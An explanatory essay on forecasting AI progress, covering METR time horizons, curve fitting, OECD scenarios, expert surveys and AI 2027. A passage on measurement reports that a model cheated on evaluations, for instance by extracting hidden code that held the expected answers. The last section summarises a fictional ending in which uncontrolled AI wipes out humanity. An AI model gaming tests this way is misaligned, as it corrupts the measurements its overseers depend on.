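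Two groups of tasks are enough for a very rough fit. The midpoints of their ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A curve of METR's type through the two March figures crosses 50% at about 50 minutes, and one through the October figures crosses at about 2.2 hours. The crossing point therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, or about once every five months. On this estimate, the agents improved at a rate within METR's range, but from a much lower level than in its tests.

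Extending the same two curves to 80% success gives horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. Success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the October curve is flatter, and tasks must be much shorter to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%. This may help explain why Naam, who compares 80% horizons, finds such slow progress at OpenAI. Neither the 50% nor the 80% growth estimate deserves much confidence, since both 80% horizons and the March 50% horizon are shorter than any task in the two groups. But a forecaster should state the success rate along with the doubling time, because the 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates.

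### The shape of the curve

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes a constant doubling time. METR compared this exponential curve with a linear and a hyperbolic one for systems released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and levels off, because the data show no slowdown. Without a visible slowdown, tiny differences in the measurements can produce very different estimates of the ceiling, which is a good reason not to fit one but isn't evidence that growth will never level off.

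Curves that later diverge may also fit past data about equally well. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours in February 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. On one curve every doubling takes four months, on another each takes 10% less time than the one before, and on a third each takes 10% more.

| Shape | Time for first three doublings | Horizon at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% slower | 13.2 months | About 320 hours |
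| Constant | 12 months | About 620 hours |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 10.8 months | About 3,100 hours |

After about a year, the three versions differ by only about five weeks in either direction, which is less than the usual gap between major releases. By the end of 2027, the fastest is almost ten times higher than the slowest. The accelerating version also can't continue indefinitely. Its doubling times add up to 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, even with infinitely many doublings, so it reaches an infinite horizon in June 2029. The formula doesn't show what would change before then.

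The curve for a single system can have the wrong shape too. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, their curves better predicted results left out of the fitting. A bootstrap can't reveal this kind of error because every redraw uses the same formula.

### How to read an uncertainty band

An uncertainty band reflects only the uncertainties that the forecaster allowed to vary. METR's bootstrap varies the tasks and the runs but treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by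 a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

This result partly answers Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If the sample was faster or slower than other professionals by the same factor on every task, all the horizons are wrong but the growth rate is right. The objection is more serious if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler points out that this bias could change the doubling time, and asks METR for the data to test it. Better timing can't fix Witkin's other main complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic.

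Forecasters can widen their bands by judgement. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40.

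By early March, Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. From there, even a doubling time of 196.5 days gives 38 hours by the end of the year, almost her 80th percentile. She had allowed for uncertainty about the growth rate, but a single release early in the year used up much of her margin.

The starting value of 12 hours is also uncertain, so a chart's band should already have some width in February 2026. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. Any error in the starting value carries through to every later date, so the 475 hours in the middle row of the window table would become 210 with the low value and 2,600 with the high one.

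### When the tests become too easy

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results did little to limit the estimate from above. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

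Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty only briefly. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated". METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

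METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks. The fitted curve still produces estimates above 16 hours, but they depend on a handful of failures and on the curve's assumed shape. If a forecaster fits a trend line that treats such an estimate as an ordinary data point, the slope will be partly an artefact of the test.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double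 every four months.

Scoring a cheated run as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Forecasters can't choose between the two scores on statistical grounds. They have to decide whether the trajectory is meant to show what a system can do or what it does when left alone with a task.

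In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Five tasks can provide evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, but are far too few to fit a horizon. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, it showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks that call for judgement.

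Longer tasks raise the limit, but calibrating them takes many hours of human work. METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Doing the same for 100 month-long tasks would take 66,800 hours, or about 33 working years, compared with 2,529 hours for the entire original study. As horizons lengthen, measurements will have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take.

### Simulating the causes

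An extended trend line gives no reason why progress should continue at the same rate. A simulation model tries to provide one by calculating progress from its causes. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised its forecasts during 2026. The core of the model is a loop:

1. Companies acquire more computing power for training AI systems and running experiments.
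2. Researchers use it to find better algorithms.
3. Training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms gives effective compute, which determines how capable the AI systems are.
4. More capable systems take over more of the coding, and later more of the decisions about which experiments to run, which speeds up step 2.

Models of this kind often borrow an equation from the economics of growth. In a simplified form, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency S is

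growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−φ)

where R is research effort and c sets the overall pace. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. If φ is above 0, further improvements get harder to find.

Suppose that better AI systems add to research effort, so that R grows in proportion to S^k. The growth rate then varies with S^(λk − φ). If λk is greater than φ, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress slows unless more people or computing power make up the difference. For example, if λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, progress accelerates when k is 1 and slows when k is 0.7. Nobody knows these values precisely enough to say whether λk is greater than φ for AI research.

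The modellers therefore use a range for each uncertain parameter. The program draws a value from every range, runs the loop forward to get one curve, and repeats this many times with new values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The share of curves in which AI automates coding by 2030, for example, is the model's probability for that event.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, has a similar loop but includes the whole economy. In GATE, effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can automate. Automation raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. GATE calculates the level of investment, which rises when investors expect automation to pay off. The AI Futures Model instead takes the growth of computing power largely as an input and models AI research in more detail. GATE is better suited to studying how an investment boom might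 sustain itself, while the AI Futures Model is better suited to studying how much AI systems might speed up their own development.

A modeller can change a simulation's inputs to answer questions that a fitted line can't, such as how much the curves would flatten if chip supplies stopped growing in 2028. But the AI Futures Model, which is a simulation, still uses METR's time horizons to estimate how close AI systems are to automating coding, so saturation and cheating affect it too.

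The evidence for the other parameters is also thin. In its study of Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. OpenAI found that its agents could complete 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs on their own, but only 35% of tasks in launching them. A model that uses a single figure for the automated share of research averages over such differences, even though the slowest step may determine the overall pace.

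New evidence can quickly change the estimates. For example, the AI Futures Project updated its timelines after METR's study came out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought the project was too confident that AI systems able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027, and put the chance somewhat below 50%.

Running a simulation more times doesn't correct its assumptions. Ten thousand curves show precisely what follows from the chosen equations and ranges, but if the equations leave out a bottleneck, such as the time experiments take to run, every curve will too. METR saw no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it got more information.

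### Why the median line may be a path that never happens

Modellers usually summarise thousands of curves by drawing a line through the median value at each date. The result looks like a typical future, but it may not match any of the simulated ones. Three invented curves are enough to show this, with time horizons in hours at the end of each year:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap in 2028 | 24 | 200 | 250 |
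| Leap in 2029 | 48 | 60 | 2,000 |
| Early lead, then stall | 96 | 100 | 110 |
| **Median at each date** | **48** | **100** | **250** |

The median line takes its value from a different curve each year. It rises smoothly, slightly more than doubling each year, but none of the three futures grows this way. Two contain a sudden leap, and the third has almost no growth after 2027.

The median line is still accurate for some purposes. If no curve ever falls, for example, the line reaches 100 hours on the median of the dates when the simulated curves reach it. But a government that used the line to plan for steady change would be unprepared for all three futures. To see how fast AI might improve from one year to the next, readers need some of the individual curves, drawn over the band or published alongside it.

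## What happens when scenarios are drawn as curves?

The OECD's four scenarios describe the state of AI in mid-2030 but leave most of the path to it unspecified. In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues draw each scenario as a curve. They had to add a measure of capability, a starting value and a rule for how the pace of progress changes, none of which is in the scenario descriptions.

A chart in the annex shows the four curves, which plot the time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate. The scenarios themselves list time horizons at a 50% success rate, for software and six other kinds of task. According to the paper, the 50% horizons are five to ten times longer than the 80% ones. The annex also gives the rules and starting values behind the 50% figures, so readers can redo the calculation.

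### From a rule to a number in 2030

The software figures start from 137 minutes, METR's original result for GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. (The annex also gives 217 minutes for GPT-5, probably a misreading of METR's "2 hours and 17 minutes", but the results fit 137.) Each scenario then has its own rule:

- In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once and stops.
- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
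- In Progress Continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

In Slows, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 7 × 1.3 = 9.1 months and the third 7 × 1.3² = 11.8 months. The total time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series, and the same reasoning works for Accelerates with 0.9 in place of 1.3. If T is the number of months since the start, then

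Continues: T = 7n

Slows: T = 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3

Accelerates: T = 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

and the horizon is 137 × 2ⁿ minutes.

The annex doesn't give a start date, but the paper's evidence ends in October 2025, 56 months before June 2030. For Slows, setting T to 56 gives 1.3ⁿ = 3.4, so n = ln 3.4 / ln 1.3 = 4.66. That many doublings multiplies 137 minutes by about 25, to 58 hours.

| Scenario | Doublings in 56 months | Calculated horizon | Published horizon |
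|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | 4.66 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | About 90,600 hours | Over 1 month |

All four match if the OECD team rounded down and counted a day as 24 hours. The start date also can't change much, because one extra month would give almost 27 days in the Continues scenario.

The method doesn't reproduce every figure for the other kinds of task. For navigating websites, a span of 56 months gives about two hours in Slows and four days in Continues, but the paper gives one hour and 14 days. No other time span produces both published values, so either the calculation used something the annex leaves out or one of the figures is wrong.

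### The one-month cap

Hobbs and colleagues don't extend any curve beyond a time horizon of one month, because they assume that horizons stop being a useful indicator of capability at that length. This cap is reasonable, but it makes the two fastest scenarios look closer than they are. The published software horizons are 24 days in Continues and "over 1 month" in Accelerates. Without the cap, the horizon in Accelerates is 155 times the one in Continues.

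The cap also hides the date at which Accelerates becomes infinite, as any curve does if its doublings keep shortening by the same percentage. T never exceeds 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, so the date is August 2031. With this 10% shortening, the limit is ten times the initial doubling time, so it comes much sooner for tasks on which AI systems have been improving faster. The last column of the table assumes that all seven curves start in October 2025.

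| Kind of task | Start | Doubling time | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 | Accelerates, 2030 | Accelerates becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | Over 1 month | 1 month | Over 1 month | November 2027 |
| Maths problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | March 2028 |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | February 2029 |
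| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month | December 2029 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month | October 2030 |
| Software | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month | August 2031 |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day | June 2042 |

For the first four kinds of task, the Accelerates curve becomes infinite before mid-2030, so it has no value at that date. Readers can't tell from the entry "over 1 month" whether the formula gives a large number or no value.

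Driving, by contrast, has time for only about three doublings by mid-2030, so making each one 10% quicker hardly matters, and the published figure is one day in both Continues and Accelerates. A rule that changes the pace with each doubling therefore affects different abilities very differently, even though the name Accelerates implies that they all speed up together.

METR, whose study supplied the starting values and doubling times, describes many of its data sources outside software as less robust. Extending the curve for computer use from 1.8 minutes to more than a month also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian found that this was false for software tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

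### The sensitivity test

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in Accelerates "relatively arbitrary" and give arrival dates for other values. If each doubling were 30% quicker than the last, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3%, it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

They don't specify how long tasks must be for the scenario to count as having arrived. The threshold can't be the one-month cap, because the Continues curve reaches that in August 2030 without any acceleration. The published years fit a threshold of about 20 doublings.

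| Each doubling is quicker by | Published year | 20 doublings | One-month cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2027 | September 2027 | August 2027 |
| 10% | By 2030, as in the scenario | Late 2030 | March 2029 |
| 3% | 2034 | August 2034 | February 2030 |
| 0% | 2037 | June 2037 | August 2030 |

Twenty doublings from 137 minutes gives a task of about 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 working years. No one can test whether an AI system can do such a task, and the annex treats the measure as unreliable long before that point. At this threshold, the difference between 3% and no acceleration is almost three years, while at the one-month cap it is six months. The test does show that small changes in an arbitrary number can move the scenario by years, but the size of the shift depends on a threshold that readers can only infer.

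### Calendar months and working months

The one-month cap is 43,830 minutes, which is about 730 hours, or 30.4 days of 24 hours each. METR's working month has 167 hours, less than a quarter as many.

The starting value of 137 minutes is working time, since METR timed people while they did the tasks. Converting the result into 24-hour days therefore makes it look much smaller than it is. The published 24 days for software in Continues are 585 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work for a professional. The 2 days in Slows are more than seven working days. A 24-hour day makes more sense for driving, because a car can drive all night.

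In the written description of Progress Continues, AI systems do many professional tasks that would take a person roughly a month. Measured in working time, the curve reaches one month in May 2029 and is well beyond the description by mid-2030. The figure of 24 days seems to match the description only because it is not in working time.

A curve that ended at one working month in mid-2030 would have to double steadily, about every nine months. It would run between the published curves for Slows and Continues, which end at 58 and 585 hours, a factor of ten apart. The space between those curves isn't an uncertainty band, because the OECD team attached no probabilities to the scenarios, and nothing in the annex suggests that outcomes between the curves are less likely than outcomes on them.

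### How the curves compare with measured progress

AI systems soon had longer horizons than any of the four curves showed. The first doubling takes seven months in every scenario, so all four curves are nearly identical until May 2026. In March 2026, for example, the Slows, Continues and Accelerates curves are all at 3.7 or 3.8 hours.

| System | Date | Continues curve | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
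| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.4 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | 3.7 hours | 16 hours or more |

The Continues curve reaches 12 hours in early 2027 and 16 hours in about May 2027, so on these figures it was more than a year behind the measurements by March 2026. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) gives the last measurement as roughly 16 hours. That measurement is the least certain because it is at the limit of METR's tasks.

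Part of the gap comes from a change in the test. When METR introduced its new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The OECD curves start from the old estimate, but the table compares them with results on the new tasks. If the Continues curve started from 214 minutes, it would give 5.3 hours for February and 5.9 for March. The February value is at the bottom of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, so the Opus 4.6 result would not clearly contradict the curve. But the March result of 16 hours would still be almost three times the curve's value.

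The comparison is cleaner for Opus 4.5, which METR tested on both sets of tasks. It scored 289 minutes on the old tasks, when the curve was at about 150, and 320 minutes on the new ones, when a curve starting from 214 would have been at about 235. Both scores are above the curve, but METR's intervals are wide enough to include it.

The result on the old tasks also exceeded the 274-minute ceiling of the Progress Stalls scenario. METR added this result to its website on 19 December 2025, more than six weeks before Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February.

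### Are the scenarios wrong, or only the curves?

Hobbs and colleagues call the exact projections "illustrative" and relied more on the literature and their interviews. Their evidence was also several months old when the paper came out. If the OECD team had presented these curves as predictions, they would have been badly wrong within half a year.

The stronger reason to separate the curves from the scenarios is that progress in software may not be typical of progress in other abilities. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. All seven kinds of task in the annex have a fairly clear test of success. None measures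 social interaction or creativity, which are among the nine abilities that define the scenarios. AI systems could therefore exceed every software curve while their social skills remain at the level described in the Progress Slows scenario.

Progress on real work may also be slower. The modest growth Naam found inside OpenAI was in 80% horizons, the measure the OECD's chart also uses. A reader who compared that chart only with METR's 50% results would think that AI systems had progressed faster than in all four scenarios.

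These arguments are a better defense of the written scenarios than of their link to the curves. The curves are supposed to make the descriptions concrete, but with newer data the same scenario names refer to quite different futures. The next table applies the OECD's rules to the original values and then to a value of 12 hours in February 2026 with a doubling time of four months.

| Scenario | Mid-2030 horizon from October 2025 values | Mid-2030 horizon from February 2026 values |
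|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 24 hours |
| Slows | 58 hours | About 800 hours |
| Continues | 585 hours | About 98,000 hours |
| Accelerates | About 90,600 hours | None, as the curve becomes infinite in June 2029 |

The updated Slows curve ends higher than the original Continues curve. The updated Continues endpoint depends heavily on the four-month doubling time, but even with the original seven months, starting from 12 hours would raise the endpoint from 585 hours to about 2,000.

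Anyone who updates a set of scenarios like this has to decide what each name refers to. If "Progress Continues" means that the recent pace continues, its description of 2030 is out of date, at least for software. If it means that AI can do month-long tasks in 2030, progress on software now has to slow down for the scenario to come true. Going from 12 hours to the published 585 by mid-2030 implies that the horizon doubles only about every nine months. The curve that showed steady progress in October 2025 therefore showed slowing progress by February. The second reading is closer to how the OECD defines its scenarios, and on that reading the curves are the part to replace.

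The curves at least made the problem visible quickly. Checking the written scenarios would require new scores on the nine indicators. The OECD finalised the existing ratings in November 2024, so they were almost a year old when the scenario team finished collecting evidence. The OECD planned to update the scales in early 2026. It has since issued a technical report on its methods, but it doesn't appear to have published new ratings by November 2026. Until it does, no one can use the OECD's own scale to tell which of the four scenarios AI is closest to.

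### Different paths to one endpoint

Even a correct description of 2030 would leave out how AI systems got there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI advancing rapidly until 2027 and then reaching a plateau. With their original inputs, software horizons would stop at about 30 hours at the end of 2027, roughly half the endpoint of Slows. With the February 2026 inputs, they would stop at about 620 hours, slightly above the endpoint of Continues. The same path could therefore end near either scenario, depending on how fast AI advances before the plateau.

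Conversely, very different stories can have the same ending. The three invented paths below all start from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and reach 620 hours in mid-2030. In the first, the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027 and then stays flat. In the second, it doubles about every nine months throughout. In the third, it doubles once by the end of 2027, stays flat for a year, and then doubles about every four months.

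| Path | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2031, at the latest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, then flat | 620 hours | 620 hours | 620 hours | 620 hours |
| Steady | 68 hours | 250 hours | 620 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Slow, then fast | 24 hours | 70 hours | 620 hours | 5,400 hours |

A scenario defined only by its endpoint does not distinguish between these paths. On the first path, employers and regulators have had two and a half years to get used to AI systems that can do such long tasks. On the third, the systems of a year earlier could only do tasks of less than two weeks, and any rules written for them may already be obsolete.

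The difference continues after 2030. A government on the first path could reasonably plan for 2031 around the systems it already has, while one on the third would have to prepare for systems with almost nine times the horizon. An endpoint in 2030 also can't show the view of some of the OECD's interviewees, who expected relatively slow progress until then but thought AI would still reach the level of Progress Accelerates in later decades.

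The OECD's written accounts of how each scenario comes about supply part of the missing information. In the Progress Continues scenario, rapid progress lasts without interruption until 2030, which rules out the first path even though its endpoint fits. Anyone who uses only the scores or the 2030 horizons will miss that. Adding each scenario's horizon at the end of 2027 and its doubling time in 2030 would be enough to tell these three paths apart.

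## How likely is each scenario, and should forecasters say?

The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) both decline to give probabilities for their scenarios. The OECD gives none because Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too uncertain to support numbers, and the experts they interviewed disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. GO-Science objects on principle to calculating probabilities under such deep uncertainty. Its scenarios also leave out new government action, so a probability for the Take-Off scenario would apply only if the UK took no new action, even though officials are expected to act on the scenarios.

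Readers will form their own view of the odds even if forecasters give none. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of the four scenarios, and a reader who sees only that might assume each has a 25% chance, which nothing in the paper supports. The interviewees' expectations matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, which already provides a rough ranking, though without numbers.

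### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate researchers had the same argument 25 years ago. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and did not rate any as more likely than the others. In 2001, it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a Stanford climate scientist, objected in *Nature* that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the upper end of that range was. He argued that if the experts refused to estimate probabilities, people who knew less would do it for them. For example, a reader might assume, though the IPCC gave no reason to, that all values in the range are equally likely, and conclude that warming has a 52% chance of exceeding 3.5°C.

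Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements. Nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often population or technology takes a certain course. They feared that probabilities based on expert opinion would look scientific and lead people to ignore how uncertain the future is.

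Forecasters give probabilities for one-off events such as elections and wars, and others can check their records, so a lack of repeated measurements is not a good reason to withhold probabilities. A better reason is that emissions depend on what governments decide, and a forecast may influence the decision. AI progress also depends on decisions that a forecast may influence.

In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), M. Granger Morgan and David Keith argue that forecasters should estimate ranges for important quantities and attach probabilities to them, because anyone who has to make a decision needs at least a rough idea of the odds. They say the ranges should be wide, since past energy forecasts were usually too confident. They also argue that detailed storylines mislead people. Each added detail makes a story less probable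 but easier to imagine, and people tend to overestimate the likelihood of what they can easily imagine. Vivid stories also distract from the futures that nobody wrote up.

### Why the probabilities may not add up

A forecaster who agrees with Morgan and Keith can't simply attach a probability to each scenario in an existing set, because the probabilities add up to 100% only if exactly one of the scenarios has to come true.

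If scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities can overstate the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives Britain a 60% chance of hesitant employers in 2030, a 50% chance of rogue AI systems, and a 30% chance of both. The first two figures add up to 110%, but the chance of at least one is 60 + 50 − 30 = 80%.

If a set of scenarios has gaps, their probabilities can add up to less than 100%. In the invented example below, two scenarios differ in the time horizon of the best AI systems in 2030. Slow covers 25 to 100 hours, centred on 50, and Fast covers 400 to 1,600 hours, centred on 800.

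| Time horizon in 2030 | Probability | Scenario that describes it | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 hours | 5% | None | Slow |
| 25 to 100 hours | 20% | Slow | Slow |
| 100 to 200 hours | 15% | None | Slow |
| 200 to 400 hours | 20% | None | Fast |
| 400 to 1,600 hours | 25% | Fast | Fast |
| Over 1,600 hours | 15% | None | Fast |

Slow has a probability of 20% and Fast has 25%, so there is a 55% chance that neither will come true.

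Forecasters could assign probabilities to ranges of capability scores instead of scenarios, as traders on Manifold did with six ranges. The ranges cover every possible score and don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to 100%. But readers learn nothing about jobs or security from a range of scores.

Another fix is to keep the scenarios and ask which one reality will most resemble. Every outcome then counts towards its closest scenario, which gives Slow 40% and Fast 60%. Readers could easily mistake Fast's 60% for the chance of a future that fits its description, which is still only 25%. The other 35 percentage points come from outcomes between the two scenarios and from those far beyond Fast.

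The result also depends on how the forecaster measures closeness. A horizon of 300 hours is six times the centre of Slow (50 hours), while the centre of Fast (800 hours) is less than three times 300, so 300 is proportionally closer to Fast. But it is 250 hours from the centre of Slow and 500 from the centre of Fast. If the forecaster measures closeness in hours, the dividing line moves from 200 to 425 hours, and Slow becomes the more likely scenario, with a probability of over 60%. Real scenarios also differ in several respects, so people have to decide how much weight to give each difference.

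### The expert panel's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, used the second repair in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of 339 experts. About 35% of the panel work in policy, 30% in computer science, 20% in economics and 15% in industry. The institute also surveyed members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

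The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes every human software engineer.

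The question about these scenarios was indirect. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out, respondents had to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The public's average for rapid progress was slightly higher, at 26%, although the public expected less progress than the experts on most other questions. Individual experts disagreed a lot. For rapid progress, the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 30%, and one expert called the scenario "unhinged". Across the whole survey, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between experts from different fields.

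They reported averages for this question because medians might not add up to 100%. For example, one person might answer 10, 30 and 60% for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, a second 20, 60 and 20%, and a third 60, 10 and 30%. The medians are 20, 30 and 30%, which add up to only 80%. The averages are 30, 33 and 37%, which add up to 100%.

### What the 23% means

Murphy and colleagues originally presented the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explains why this was a mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert may have a different answer to each of these questions: "How likely is rapid progress?", "How likely is the panel to choose it?", and "What percentage of the panel will choose it?"

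In titotal's example, an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects about 49 members of a 57-person panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she still expects about 11 to choose "rapid". The expected number is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20

or 35% of the panel. This is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by their squared error, as it does. If it used the absolute error instead, she should give the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 people or 19%. Her belief about AI is the same in both cases.

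The calculation also works in reverse. If the same expert had answered 23% to the question in the survey, her own probability of rapid progress would have been only about 6%. But nobody can correct the published average this way, because the survey didn't ask the experts how reliable they thought the panel was. Many respondents may also have answered the simpler question by mistake, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had.

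The institute corrected the wording, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version in his blog. But it defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, while a prediction about the panel's answers can be scored. The institute also trusts the panel more than any single member, and pointed out that its main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepts much of this but would have asked for the experts' own probabilities first, and then about the panel. Asking both would have taken little extra effort, and readers would now know what the experts believe.

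A commenter on titotal's article argued that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress, since users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect a reliable general household robot only in mid-2032. The institute replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, just as Slow in the small example includes everything under 25 hours. This is correct, but it means that the 28% isn't a forecast of the scenario as described. Murphy and colleagues add to the confusion by summarising the slow scenario as a plateau close to current levels, although it includes a robot that can load a dishwasher. The scenario's description may also have influenced the answers by making a lot of progress look like the minimum.

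### Later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel for the eighth time in April and May 2026. It asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) doesn't include the answers.

The institute did repeat a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the question's scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts gave level 8 or higher an average probability of 63% in summer 2025 and 70% in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and only 0.07 for the public. The levels don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added together, though people may disagree about which level AI has reached.

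The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this by 2050. Reporting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without that condition would be wrong, because an 80% chance that it happens before 2100 and a 50% chance that, if so, it happens by 2050 give only a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

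### One detailed story

AI 2027 contains far more detail than any of the panel's scenarios. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story up to its ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

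AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In the one they wrote first, the race continues and AI systems that humans no longer control eventually wipe out humanity. They added the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They didn't choose it for its likelihood, so readers shouldn't take the two endings as a 50:50 forecast.

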